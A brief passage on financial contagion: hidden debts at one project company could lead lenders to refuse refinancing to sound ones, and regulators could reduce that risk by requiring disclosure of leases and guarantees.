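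If one project company turned out to have hidden debts, lenders might also refuse to refinance sound ones, because they couldn't tell which others had hidden debts. Regulators could reduce that danger by making companies disclose their leases and guarantees while credit is still available.
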